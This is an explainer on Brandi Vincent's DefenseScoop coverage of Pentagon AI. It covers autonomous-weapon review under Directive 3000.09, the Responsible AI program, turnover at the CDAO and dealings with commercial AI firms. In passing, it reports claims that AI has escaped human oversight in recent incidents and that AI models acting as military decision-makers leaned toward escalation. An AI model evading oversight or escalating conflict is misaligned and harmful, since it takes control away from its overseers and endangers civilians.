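# Recurring themes in Brandi Vincent's Pentagon AI reporting: speed versus responsibility

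## Who is Brandi Vincent, and how does she report on the Pentagon's use of AI?

Brandi Vincent is an American journalist and a senior reporter at DefenseScoop, a trade news site about technology in the US military. Since the site opened in September 2022, she has covered how the US Department of Defense (DOD, or "the Pentagon") buys, tests and uses artificial intelligence. Speed and responsibility often come up together in her coverage. Defense officials want to get AI to troops quickly because they expect rivals to do the same. Other people, including some inside the department, ask who makes sure that the systems are safe, lawful and under human control. Vincent writes news, not commentary, so readers must infer any themes from what she covers and whom she quotes.

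Vincent grew up in Louisiana and earned a master's degree in journalism at the University of Maryland. She wrote for FedScoop, DefenseScoop's sister site on federal technology, before DefenseScoop existed. Her FedScoop author page lists a long-form documentary and earlier jobs at Nextgov (another federal technology outlet), Snapchat and NBC. In 2024 she won the Best New Journalist prize at the Defence Media Awards, and Defence Media Dinner's *The 2023 Defence Media Awards* (2023) lists her as a finalist in three categories the year before. The awards come from within the trade, and arms makers sponsor many of the categories. The ammunition company Nammo, for example, sponsored the 2023 prize for young journalists. The 2024 prize is therefore better evidence of her standing among defense reporters than of how outsiders judge her work.

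The publisher Scoop News Group (2022) launched DefenseScoop with a small team that included the reporters Vincent and Mark Pomerleau and the managing editor Jon Harper. It wanted readers at every level, from IT staff in the military services to the Pentagon's political leaders. Many of Vincent's readers are therefore the people she reports on or those who sell to them. That probably explains why she writes so much about who reports to whom, what a contract is worth and which office has lost its director.

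AI is one of several beats for Vincent, who also covers drones and unidentified aerial phenomena (once known as UFOs). DefenseScoop's *Brandi Vincent* page carried eight headlines in about October 2024, and editors had filed four of them under AI. The others included a piece on how WiFi lifted sailors' morale in the Red Sea. A later version of the page featured Taiwan's drone industry and the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS.

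### The institutions in her stories

In 2025 President Donald Trump rebranded DOD as the Department of War by executive order. Vincent still writes "DOD" and often explains that formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.

The office that appears most in Vincent's AI coverage is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. "CDAO" also refers to the official who runs it. The Pentagon announced the office in late 2021, and it was fully operating in 2022. Vincent's July 2025 DefenseScoop story, *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*, lists the four bodies that went into it: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, previously the department's main AI office; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; the Office of the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a data analytics program. The CDAO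 came under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in August 2025, and has been called the Super Intelligence Office since autumn 2026.

The Maven Smart System is named after Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have computers pick out objects in drone video. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, built the current system. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) describes the system as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, following events on the battlefield and combining intelligence.

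GenAI.mil is a more everyday tool, a portal that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 and intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. In *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official account of the launch, Lopez (2025) reports that some employees thought the first pop-up invitation was a cybersecurity test. At first, the portal offered only Google's Gemini models. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

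### Story types and sources

Most of her AI stories fit one of six types, though the labels are only a convenience and a story can fit two.

Vincent's simplest type of story is the personnel scoop. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) reported, before the official announcement, that Douglas Matty was leaving the CDAO for a missile defense program. She also reports on memos she has obtained. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) used a one-page memo to lay out the timetable for a new drone command. Other stories come from conferences. In September 2026, she and other reporters questioned Michael on the sidelines of an industry event, and he told them that about 90% of classified work had moved off the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That story,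 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), also includes anonymous accounts from two officials with access to GenAI.mil, who told her what they could and could not do with it.

Some of Vincent's stories are about questions that officials did not answer. For DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), she asked for months which weapons had gone through a required review, and officials would not tell her. The last type of story gathers the views of outside experts, as in November 2026, when former officials urged the renamed AI office to be open about who runs its programs.

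The same people seem to appear often in Vincent's stories, though nobody has tallied her quotations. They include two Pentagon leaders, Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary under President Joe Biden, and Michael under Trump, as well as Matthew Johnson and John Turner from the CDAO. Emelia Probasco and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are regular outside voices. Some of the outside experts used to work for the department. Savan Kong, who criticized the AI office's silence in the November story, runs a startup and was DOD's first chief experience officer.

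### One story in detail: the classification pilot

On October 7, 2026, Vincent and her colleague Drew F. Lawrence published *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* in DefenseScoop. They started from a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had issued two days earlier. Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of software that helps classify military information by how secret it is. The Air Force had developed the software, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), and the Air Force's top civilian official would oversee the trial. If the trial went well, ACME would become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Defense Department's original classification decisions.

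The reporters add that specially designated human officials have historically made such decisions. In the words they quote from the memo, a "reference" for decisions could mean either a system that makes them or a well-kept record of decisions that people still make.

Vincent and Lawrence attribute the reasons for the change to Feinberg, who blamed the existing procedures for wrong classifications, data stuck in separate systems and a loss of public trust. They put his strongest words, such as "dysfunction", in quotation marks and introduce his argument with verbs like "framed" and "claims". As evidence that the order exists, they cite the memo itself, a source familiar with the matter and an Air Force spokesperson who said the service would comply. For its merits, they turn to a public notice from August, in which officials asked industry for help with a process that relied on outdated programs,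 produced many errors and had left a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Readers can look up the notice but not the memo, though the notice also comes from the military, so it is hardly an independent check.

A single paragraph then gives the wider context. The reporters write that the public is deeply worried about AI and that AI has escaped human oversight in several recent incidents. They follow this with the response of defense officials, who argue that the technology is too powerful to set aside while adversaries use it. The reporters attribute this argument to the officials, but they state the claim about incidents in their own voice and don't name any of the incidents in that paragraph.

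Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the one outside expert, and he does not take a side. He thinks Feinberg is right about over-classification, which can keep information from allies who need it, and he expects automation to help. He also sees ways for it to go wrong:

- The software could mislabel a sensitive document and share it before anyone notices, and it could make such mistakes faster than people do.
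- An adversary could get at the information through an ally with weaker cybersecurity.
- Someone could piece together a secret from many declassified fragments, each harmless alone.

He also wondered whether the pilot was too short. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when the reporters asked which AI models it would use and whether it had concerns of its own.

### Background paragraphs that return

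Vincent reuses explanatory paragraphs from story to story with small changes, because a news reporter can't assume that today's reader saw last month's story. In August 2026 she defined frontier AI as the most advanced and capable models "pushing the boundaries of machine intelligence". She ended her definition with the same phrase in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published on October 8.

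Vincent's themes appear alongside her definitions. The October 8 story is about a bill that would make large AI contractors report security problems to the Pentagon, and it has little to do with ACME. Yet it includes much the same passage as the previous day's classification story. Vincent first cites research in which AI models, acting as military decision-makers under time pressure, leaned towards escalation. Her next paragraph opens with "Still" and gives the officials' case for using AI to speed up decisions. In both stories, risk and urgency appear together more in the background she supplies than in the event she is reporting.

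Attributions can also get lost when Vincent reuses a phrase. In May 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported an "exodus of senior leaders and other technical employees", a description Vincent attributed to anonymous current and former officials. She repeated the phrase in July and December, both times as fact. She had good grounds, since the May story named several people who had left and more departures followed. Still, a reader who came to the subject in December could not tell that the word "exodus" originally came from anonymous sources.

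Repetition also makes a theme look bigger to anyone counting mentions. Between August 31 and October 21, 2026, at least four of Vincent's stories retold the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The dispute was central to two of them, the article on the move away from Anthropic and *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026), but only background in the pieces on GenAI.mil and the Senate bill.

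### Limits of the method

Vincent depends on access to the people she covers. In September 2024 she travelled to London with Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary. In June 2025 she joined Navy officials on a panel at an event that her publisher, Scoop News Group, organized. Access gets her answers that a press office would not give, but it could also make a reporter cautious about what she writes. There is no good way to measure that effect from the outside, though she has still written stories the Pentagon would not have chosen, on staff departures and unanswered questions.

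Vincent's anonymous sources vary widely. The officials who described the CDAO's troubles in May 2025 presumably had something to lose, and perhaps had grievances too. In the August 2026 story on GenAI.mil, a person she calls a War Department official praised the new chatbots in the language of a press release ("We are moving at wartime speed"). Readers can't check either kind of source, but only the first reveals anything the department might want to hide. When Vincent writes that the Pentagon did not immediately comment, officials may just not have replied before her deadline. Months of refusals over the weapon reviews are much stronger evidence that officials did not want to talk.

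Vincent wrote or co-wrote every story discussed here, and each bears on at least one of four subjects: safeguards on military AI, human judgment over autonomous weapons, turnover at the Pentagon's AI office, and reliance on commercial AI firms. Because the stories were selected for relevance rather than at random, they can show that a theme recurs over the years, but not how much of her work it takes up. Her DefenseScoop archive runs to at least 64 pages of headlines, and nobody has published a count of its topics.

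## What has she reported about safeguards on military AI and autonomous weapons?

Vincent's reporting on safeguards starts in June 2022, a few months before DefenseScoop opened, when she confirmed for FedScoop that Diane Staheli would lead the CDAO's division for Responsible AI (RAI), the program that tries to keep the Pentagon's AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. Staheli came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she had worked on how people and AI systems interact. In the story, now on DefenseScoop as *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*, Vincent noted that the department's first AI ethics lead, Alka Patel, had left almost nine months earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later looked into the program's staffing.

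Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, signed the RAI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in the same month, a plan for putting the department's AI Ethical Principles into practice. One of its main products was the RAI Toolkit, which helps project teams check their work against those principles. In October 2024 the CDAO demonstrated the toolkit at an invitation-only forum in Reston, Virginia. Hicks told the audience in a recorded speech that almost 60 nations had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of norms the US launched in February 2023. For DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), Vincent used archived web pages to identify recent endorsers, including Ukraine, Israel and Ethiopia.

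At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present agreed to 20 principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The US and China did not sign, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The principles were separate from the US's own earlier declaration, so refusing to sign them did not withdraw the US from it. Neither pledge is legally binding. American weapons programs are bound by domestic rules, and the most important of these for autonomy is Directive 3000.09.

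### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and Hicks approved a new version in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected, or a specific group of targets the operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile that can attack only the five tanks an officer has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for and attacks any tank of that model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

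Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which presumably lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. It also requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators need training, controls they can understand, feedback on the system's status and clear steps for switching functions on and off. They remain bound by the law of war.

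None of this requires a person to approve each strike. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the Harpy as one example. This Israeli drone can circle an area for up to nine hours, wait for signals that match a stored library of enemy radars, and attack the source. A commander exercises judgment by deciding where and when to launch it, and nobody has to confirm the particular radar before it attacks.

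Allen quoted an Army colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons and wrongly believed that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an attack. The 2023 version of the directive did not add such a rule. Yet in June 2026 a defense official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is defensible if the official meant that a person decides to use the weapon, but wrong if they meant that a person approves each target.

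The main check on autonomous weapons is two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). Three officials must approve the weapon each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
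| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and doctrine show that they can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including of what an adversary might do | Tests have assessed performance and shown that the team can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |
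| AI (the sixth requirement) | Plans exist to follow the AI Ethical Principles and the RAI strategy | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with both |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the reviews, so the general rule on human judgment would still apply.

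Outside readers disagreed about how strict the 2023 version was. The trade site Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and that experts found it helpful because it made the process clearer. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both judgments can be true, since a clearer process can help the people who build such weapons without satisfying those who want tighter limits.

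### A drone goes through the toolkit

A weapons team has to show reviewers that it meets the sixth requirement, and in 2024 the CDAO was building a version of the RAI Toolkit to help. Matthew Johnson, then the office's acting RAI chief, described it to Vincent that April for DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon’s autonomous weapon reviews*. "Obviously, the 3000.09 process is not optional," he told her, but a team could show that it met the requirement without using the toolkit.

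Suppose a team wants to build a drone that flies to a set area, uses a camera and an AI model to find mobile missile launchers, and attacks them without human approval. It would need both reviews because it chooses its own targets. Johnson outlined three stages, but the details of the drone are invented.

The team would begin with assessments and checklists based on the five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For reliability, for example, the team would have to state what the drone is for and whether tests cover that use. It might find that nearly all the training images show launchers in deserts, although commanders also want to use the drone in forests.

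The answers would then lead the team to suitable tools. For the forest problem, one might be a way to test the model on unfamiliar terrain and measure how often it mistakes a truck for a launcher. For "traceable", the team might document where its images came from. For "governable", it would need to show that an operator can disengage or deactivate a drone that behaves in unintended ways.

Finally, the team would put together a package for the reviewers. Before development, it could contain plans for the forest tests, but before fielding, the reviewers would want the results. Johnson said a team could use the package for the sixth requirement alone or for all of them, which would save the team from answering overlapping questions several times. Even with the toolkit, if the drone kept confusing trucks with launchers, three senior officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

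Johnson also wanted data on whether future policies should include the same requirement. He said this was the first policy with a review process that made people demonstrate consistency with the ethical principles. The public may never see the data, because he expected the version of the toolkit for autonomous weapons to be classified.

### Which weapons have gone through review?

Vincent had already run into this secrecy. Her October 2023 DefenseScoop story on the months of unanswered questions contrasted the department's silence with what it had disclosed earlier. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through it. By September 2023, a spokesperson would not comment on the review process for any particular weapon or explain why.

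Officials may have stopped answering because they now had something to hide, or because they had adopted a stricter rule on disclosure. One remark in the story points to the first explanation. In August 2023 a senior defense expert told Vincent that "we have started that process" and that the details were not unclassified. But the expert could have meant preliminary discussions rather than a full review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, spoke only of "lots of conversations" about different systems.

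The question was more pressing because Hicks had just launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She insisted that Replicator was "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but without a list of reviewed systems, nobody outside the department could check how many of its drones, if any, fell under the directive. In June 2026, Vincent still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews. Her reporting shows that the Pentagon's written policy requires a demanding review, but not how often reviews have taken place or whether one has ever stopped a weapon.

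### Two plans to revisit the directive

At the October 2024 forum, John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, confirmed to Vincent that the Pentagon would review the directive. The department wanted to make sure it complied with President Joe Biden's new national security memorandum on AI, which set out new risk practices for federal agencies. Turner later sent Vincent a statement, which she added to DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024) on November 5, describing the directive's approval processes as "well positioned" to absorb the new practices. His wording suggests a modest adjustment more than a rewrite.

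President Donald Trump canceled Biden's memorandum before any such revision appeared. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, he ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by about September 3, and a review every year. The new memorandum is mostly about speed, and in it Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable for how the military uses AI. It does not include the phrase "human judgment".

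In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Vincent covered the order through a letter her outlet had obtained. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that an ally would expel American forces from its bases. He asked for answers by June 26.

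Horowitz, who had by then left the Pentagon, was calmer. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that Congress could help by requiring human judgment by law. A Senate defense bill would do part of that by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the directive, the bill does not define those levels.

There was no sign of a published revision by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text seems to be the latest public version. The Pentagon could have finished an update without releasing it.

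### Ninety seconds to react

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the case for faster weapons in February 2026 while speaking to reporters about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026) reports that Michael asked how the military should take down a drone swarm if human reactions are too slow. He also imagined a hypersonic missile from China that leaves "90 seconds to take it down". In his view, laws and regulations, not a private company, should decide how to handle such cases.

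The directive already allows for much of this. It exempts a defensive weapon from the senior reviews if the weapon meets these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- It attacks equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defense for a base with people on it, or for a crewed vehicle or ship, against an attack that is very fast or arrives in overwhelming numbers.

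The exemption would cover a gun that shoots down a swarm attacking an American base, or a ship's defenses against an incoming missile. Hicks pointed out in 2023 that the military had used Aegis destroyers and Phalanx defense systems for decades. An interceptor that protects a city might fall outside the exemption, in which case it would need the two reviews. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, would be one of the three officials who decide the first review.

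Michael's examples therefore give no strong reason to loosen the directive, and he did not say that they did. His argument is more relevant to Anthropic's terms, because a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons might rule out a defensive system that the directive permits. But the need for speed alone does not make a frontier model necessary, since, as Allen noted, ordinary software can already make some weapons highly autonomous.

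Critics of fast AI targeting agree with Michael that people are slow, but they conclude that human approval might not be enough to keep control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses gave Congress this warning at a September hearing. As AI identifies and recommends more targets, people have less time to step in. An officer who approves a long list of targets at the software's pace is still in the loop but may have no real chance to catch a mistake.

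Michael's argument is persuasive for defense against incoming weapons but much weaker for choosing targets on the ground. A missile in flight will hit something within seconds, so waiting is clearly dangerous. A building will usually still be there in an hour, which leaves time to check what it is. During the war with Iran in 2026, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, and more speed would not have prevented that mistake. Defensive systems can also make mistakes, however, and Gallego's worry about friendly fire applies to them too.

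The directive is of limited help with targeting software. If software suggests targets and an operator selects them, the weapon then used counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under scrutiny, but it could also overwhelm reviewers, because software changes far more often than missiles do.

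### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Vincent's latest stories on autonomous weapons cover an organization meant to put more of them into use. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Hegseth wanted the team to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) covered a related attempt to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones.

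Under the memo that Vincent obtained in December, Project Agincourt was to send guidance to the forces by December 4, consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

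Neither of Vincent's two stories on the command mentions human judgment, Directive 3000.09 or the senior reviews. She was reporting on a speech and a one-page memo, and the omission is not surprising in a quick news story if neither source mentioned human control. It also does not show that the command will ignore the directive. But she had written about the planned rewrite of the directive only three months before Hegseth's speech, and a sentence on whether the rewrite was finished would have told readers which rules the new command would work under.

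The 2023 directive would apply to the command in any case. It requires combatant commanders to get senior approval before using or modifying autonomous weapons in certain ways. If the command also gets the power to develop weapons, as its promised "service-like authorities" suggest, someone will have to submit those weapons for review, but Vincent has not yet reported who.

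## What has her coverage shown about turnover at the Pentagon's AI office?

The Pentagon's Responsible AI program belongs to the CDAO, so it depends partly on who runs that office and how long they stay. The office has had four permanent chiefs since 2022. Vincent reported two of their departures before the Pentagon announced them.

| Chief | In the job | Background | Why the job changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
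| Craig Martell | April 2022 to April 2024 | Head of machine learning at Lyft | Said he had finished setting up the office |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 | Senior Pentagon acquisition official | Left as the administration changed |
| Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 | Army officer for 30 years | Moved to Golden Dome, the missile defense program |
| Andrew Mapes (acting) | December 2025 to January 2026 | The office's principal deputy | Filled in until Stanley arrived |
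| Cameron Stanley | Since January 2026 | Amazon Web Services; earlier, chief of Project Maven | Still in the job in November 2026 |

Plumb and Matty each held the top job for less than a year. Stanley has already stayed longer than either, so the position has had less turnover in 2026 than in 2025.

Vincent broke the news of Martell's departure in March 2024, in DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon’s first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart*, and C4ISRNET's *Martell, Lyft exec turned Pentagon AI boss, leaving job in April* credited her outlet with it. The Pentagon gave C4ISRNET no reason for the departure. Martell told Vincent that Kathleen Hicks had hired him to "stand up" the office, which meant giving it a strategy, plans and a structure, and that he had done so. That is a plausible reason to leave after two years, but in May 2023 DefenseScoop had obtained internal documents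 suggesting that some staff were deeply dissatisfied with their senior leaders. At least some of the discontent therefore predates the second Trump administration.

### The departures of 2025

Vincent's fullest account of the departures is her May 2025 story for DefenseScoop. She combined anonymous interviews with social media posts and public reports to identify people who had left these posts:

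- deputy for mission analytics (Garrett Berntsen)
- acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance (Bonnie Evangelista)
- deputy for advanced command-and-control acceleration (Jock Padgett)
- lead of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which try out new ways for commands to share data (Matt Strohmeyer)
- director of the Defense Digital Service (Jennifer Hay, whose team left too)

The Pentagon had not publicly named replacements for any of them, or for the office's algorithmic warfare chief or the head of its Advana data platform. One official told Vincent that the office was "clearly in crisis". Several sources said staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, had been calling current and former employees to ask about the office's leadership and culture.

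The office did not comment on the alleged exodus before Vincent's deadline, or disclose how many of its people had taken the administration's offers to resign. A defense official told her that many of the changes were "aligned to continuous improvements that align human capital to organizational functions". The only number the official gave, about 22,000 approved resignations in the first round, covered the whole department. Vincent's story shows that several senior posts were empty, but not what share of the staff had left, and the word "crisis" reflects the judgment of one unnamed person.

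That July, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* that the office had abolished its chief technology officer post and the directorate under it. She found the change in budget documents, where officials had written that the post "no longer exists or manages resources". The directorate had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told her that closing it had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff, but declined to explain where the people and money had gone. Much of the $340 million may have moved to other parts of the office, so the figure does not measure savings.

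Also in July, Vincent reported for DefenseScoop that Margie Palmieri would leave in August. Palmieri had been the office's deputy chief since early 2022 and had run it several times between permanent chiefs, most recently as Trump began his second term. She was probably best placed to remember why earlier leaders made their decisions.

### The move under research and engineering

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael's research and engineering directorate. The CDAO's chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Vincent described the order from a leaked copy of the memo in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*, and the office confirmed the move in a public statement six days later (CDAO, 2025).

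Feinberg wanted one technology chief in charge of AI from research to use in the field. He gave Michael's staff 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter and a plan for who should manage Advana and Maven. A defense official told Vincent that the move would not add layers of review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called the move a demotion.

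Mapes disagreed. In an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he acknowledged the worry about "moving AI down" but said the move had made AI more prominent and the office faster. For example, he said the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office. That would free up some time, and the Pentagon did open GenAI.mil four months after the move. But Mapes was defending a change made by his own superiors, and he offered no measure of speed before and after it. The department may have better evidence. When Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment in January 2026, he told the new team to develop measures of how quickly it deployed AI and report on them at least monthly, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

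In December 2025, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop that Congress had received notice of Matty's transfer to Golden Dome. His departure differs from most of the others because the Pentagon kept him and moved him to another of the president's priorities. The AI office still had to find its third permanent chief in two years.

### Why did people leave?

Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, linked the loss of leaders and technical staff to Trump's campaign to shrink the government. That explanation fits the timing and scale of cuts elsewhere in the Pentagon, which shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, more than 10 percent of its workforce, with little analysis of the effects, according to a GAO report covered in Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). However, the official who spoke of a crisis told Vincent that some had left "simply by choice".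 The two causes are hard to separate, because a person who accepts an offer to resign is both responding to the cuts and making a choice.

Uncertainty about the office's future probably pushed some people out as well. In May 2025 officials told Vincent that the government was considering merging the CDAO with other bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Rumors of a merger could have contributed to the spring departures, whereas Feinberg's order came too late to explain them. By July the new leaders had not publicly set out their plans.

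One of two further explanations Michael has given Vincent is that people skilled in AI can earn far more in private industry. He told her he was on a "recruiting binge" and set aside time on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays" to email, call and interview candidates. Better pay explains why these people could afford to leave and why they are hard to replace. It explains less well why so many left within a few months, since technology companies already paid more than the government before 2025.

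His other explanation is that the office was not producing enough. "Because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left," he said. He may be partly right. Martell had argued in February 2024 that the office needed to get its data, staff and governance right before it delivered AI, or it would end up with isolated systems that did not work together. An engineer who wanted to see products in use might have found that slow. But Vincent also credits the early office with delivering a first working version of the Pentagon's planned network for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders.

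Michael is also not the best witness. He told Vincent that he had been in the building only since May 20, 2025, and knew the earlier history from the outside. Her first story on the departures had appeared before then. His account also blames earlier leaders rather than cuts made by the administration he serves. Testimony from the people she named in May would be worth more than his, but none of them gave their reasons in the story. On the present evidence, the cuts and the uncertainty best explain the timing of the departures.

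### A new name and a shorter list of leaders

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official letters, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon announced on November 13 that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In her November 24 story, Vincent pointed out that the new term doesn't change existing AI rules or mark a technical breakthrough.

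She was more interested in the biographies that had disappeared from the office's website. In September, CDAO's Leadership page had biographies of nine officials, including the heads of the Maven and data platform programs and the deputies for warfighting, intelligence and policy. By late November, it listed only Stanley and Mapes.

One of the missing names was Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. Vincent had reported her appointment as director of the Maven Smart System program in August, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Solsbury was to work with the military services to spread Palantir's software through their forces. Feinberg had ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of September. In November an anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer had the job and that several other senior posts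 were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven or what Solsbury was doing. If the source was right, Maven lost its director within months of her appointment, around the time it was due to become permanent.

This could all be routine. Savan Kong, the former DOD official, criticized the office's silence but also told Vincent that "reorganizing is normal" and that new teams are entitled to make changes. The Pentagon had said the name change would take several weeks, and her story appeared 11 days after the announcement, so web designers may not have put the other biographies back yet.

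Kong objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Companies, members of Congress and troops who rely on the software need to know whom to hold accountable for it. An unfinished website also doesn't explain why spokespeople could not answer a direct question about one job. Their failure to answer is better evidence of a problem than the missing biographies, but it is still weak evidence that the post was vacant, a claim that comes from a single anonymous source.

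### Did turnover weaken the safeguards?

The best evidence on this question comes from government auditors, not Vincent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines how the Pentagon has carried out its Responsible AI policy. The auditors did the review from September 2024 to October 2026 at a Senate committee's request. They interviewed officials, checked the CDAO's records and surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies.

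GAO found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department have discussed shared problems since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit closely, reports that four parts of the department ran into difficulties during the gap that collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own AI governance system and struggled to learn what others were doing. The council has since resumed, but it still has no charter defining roles or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

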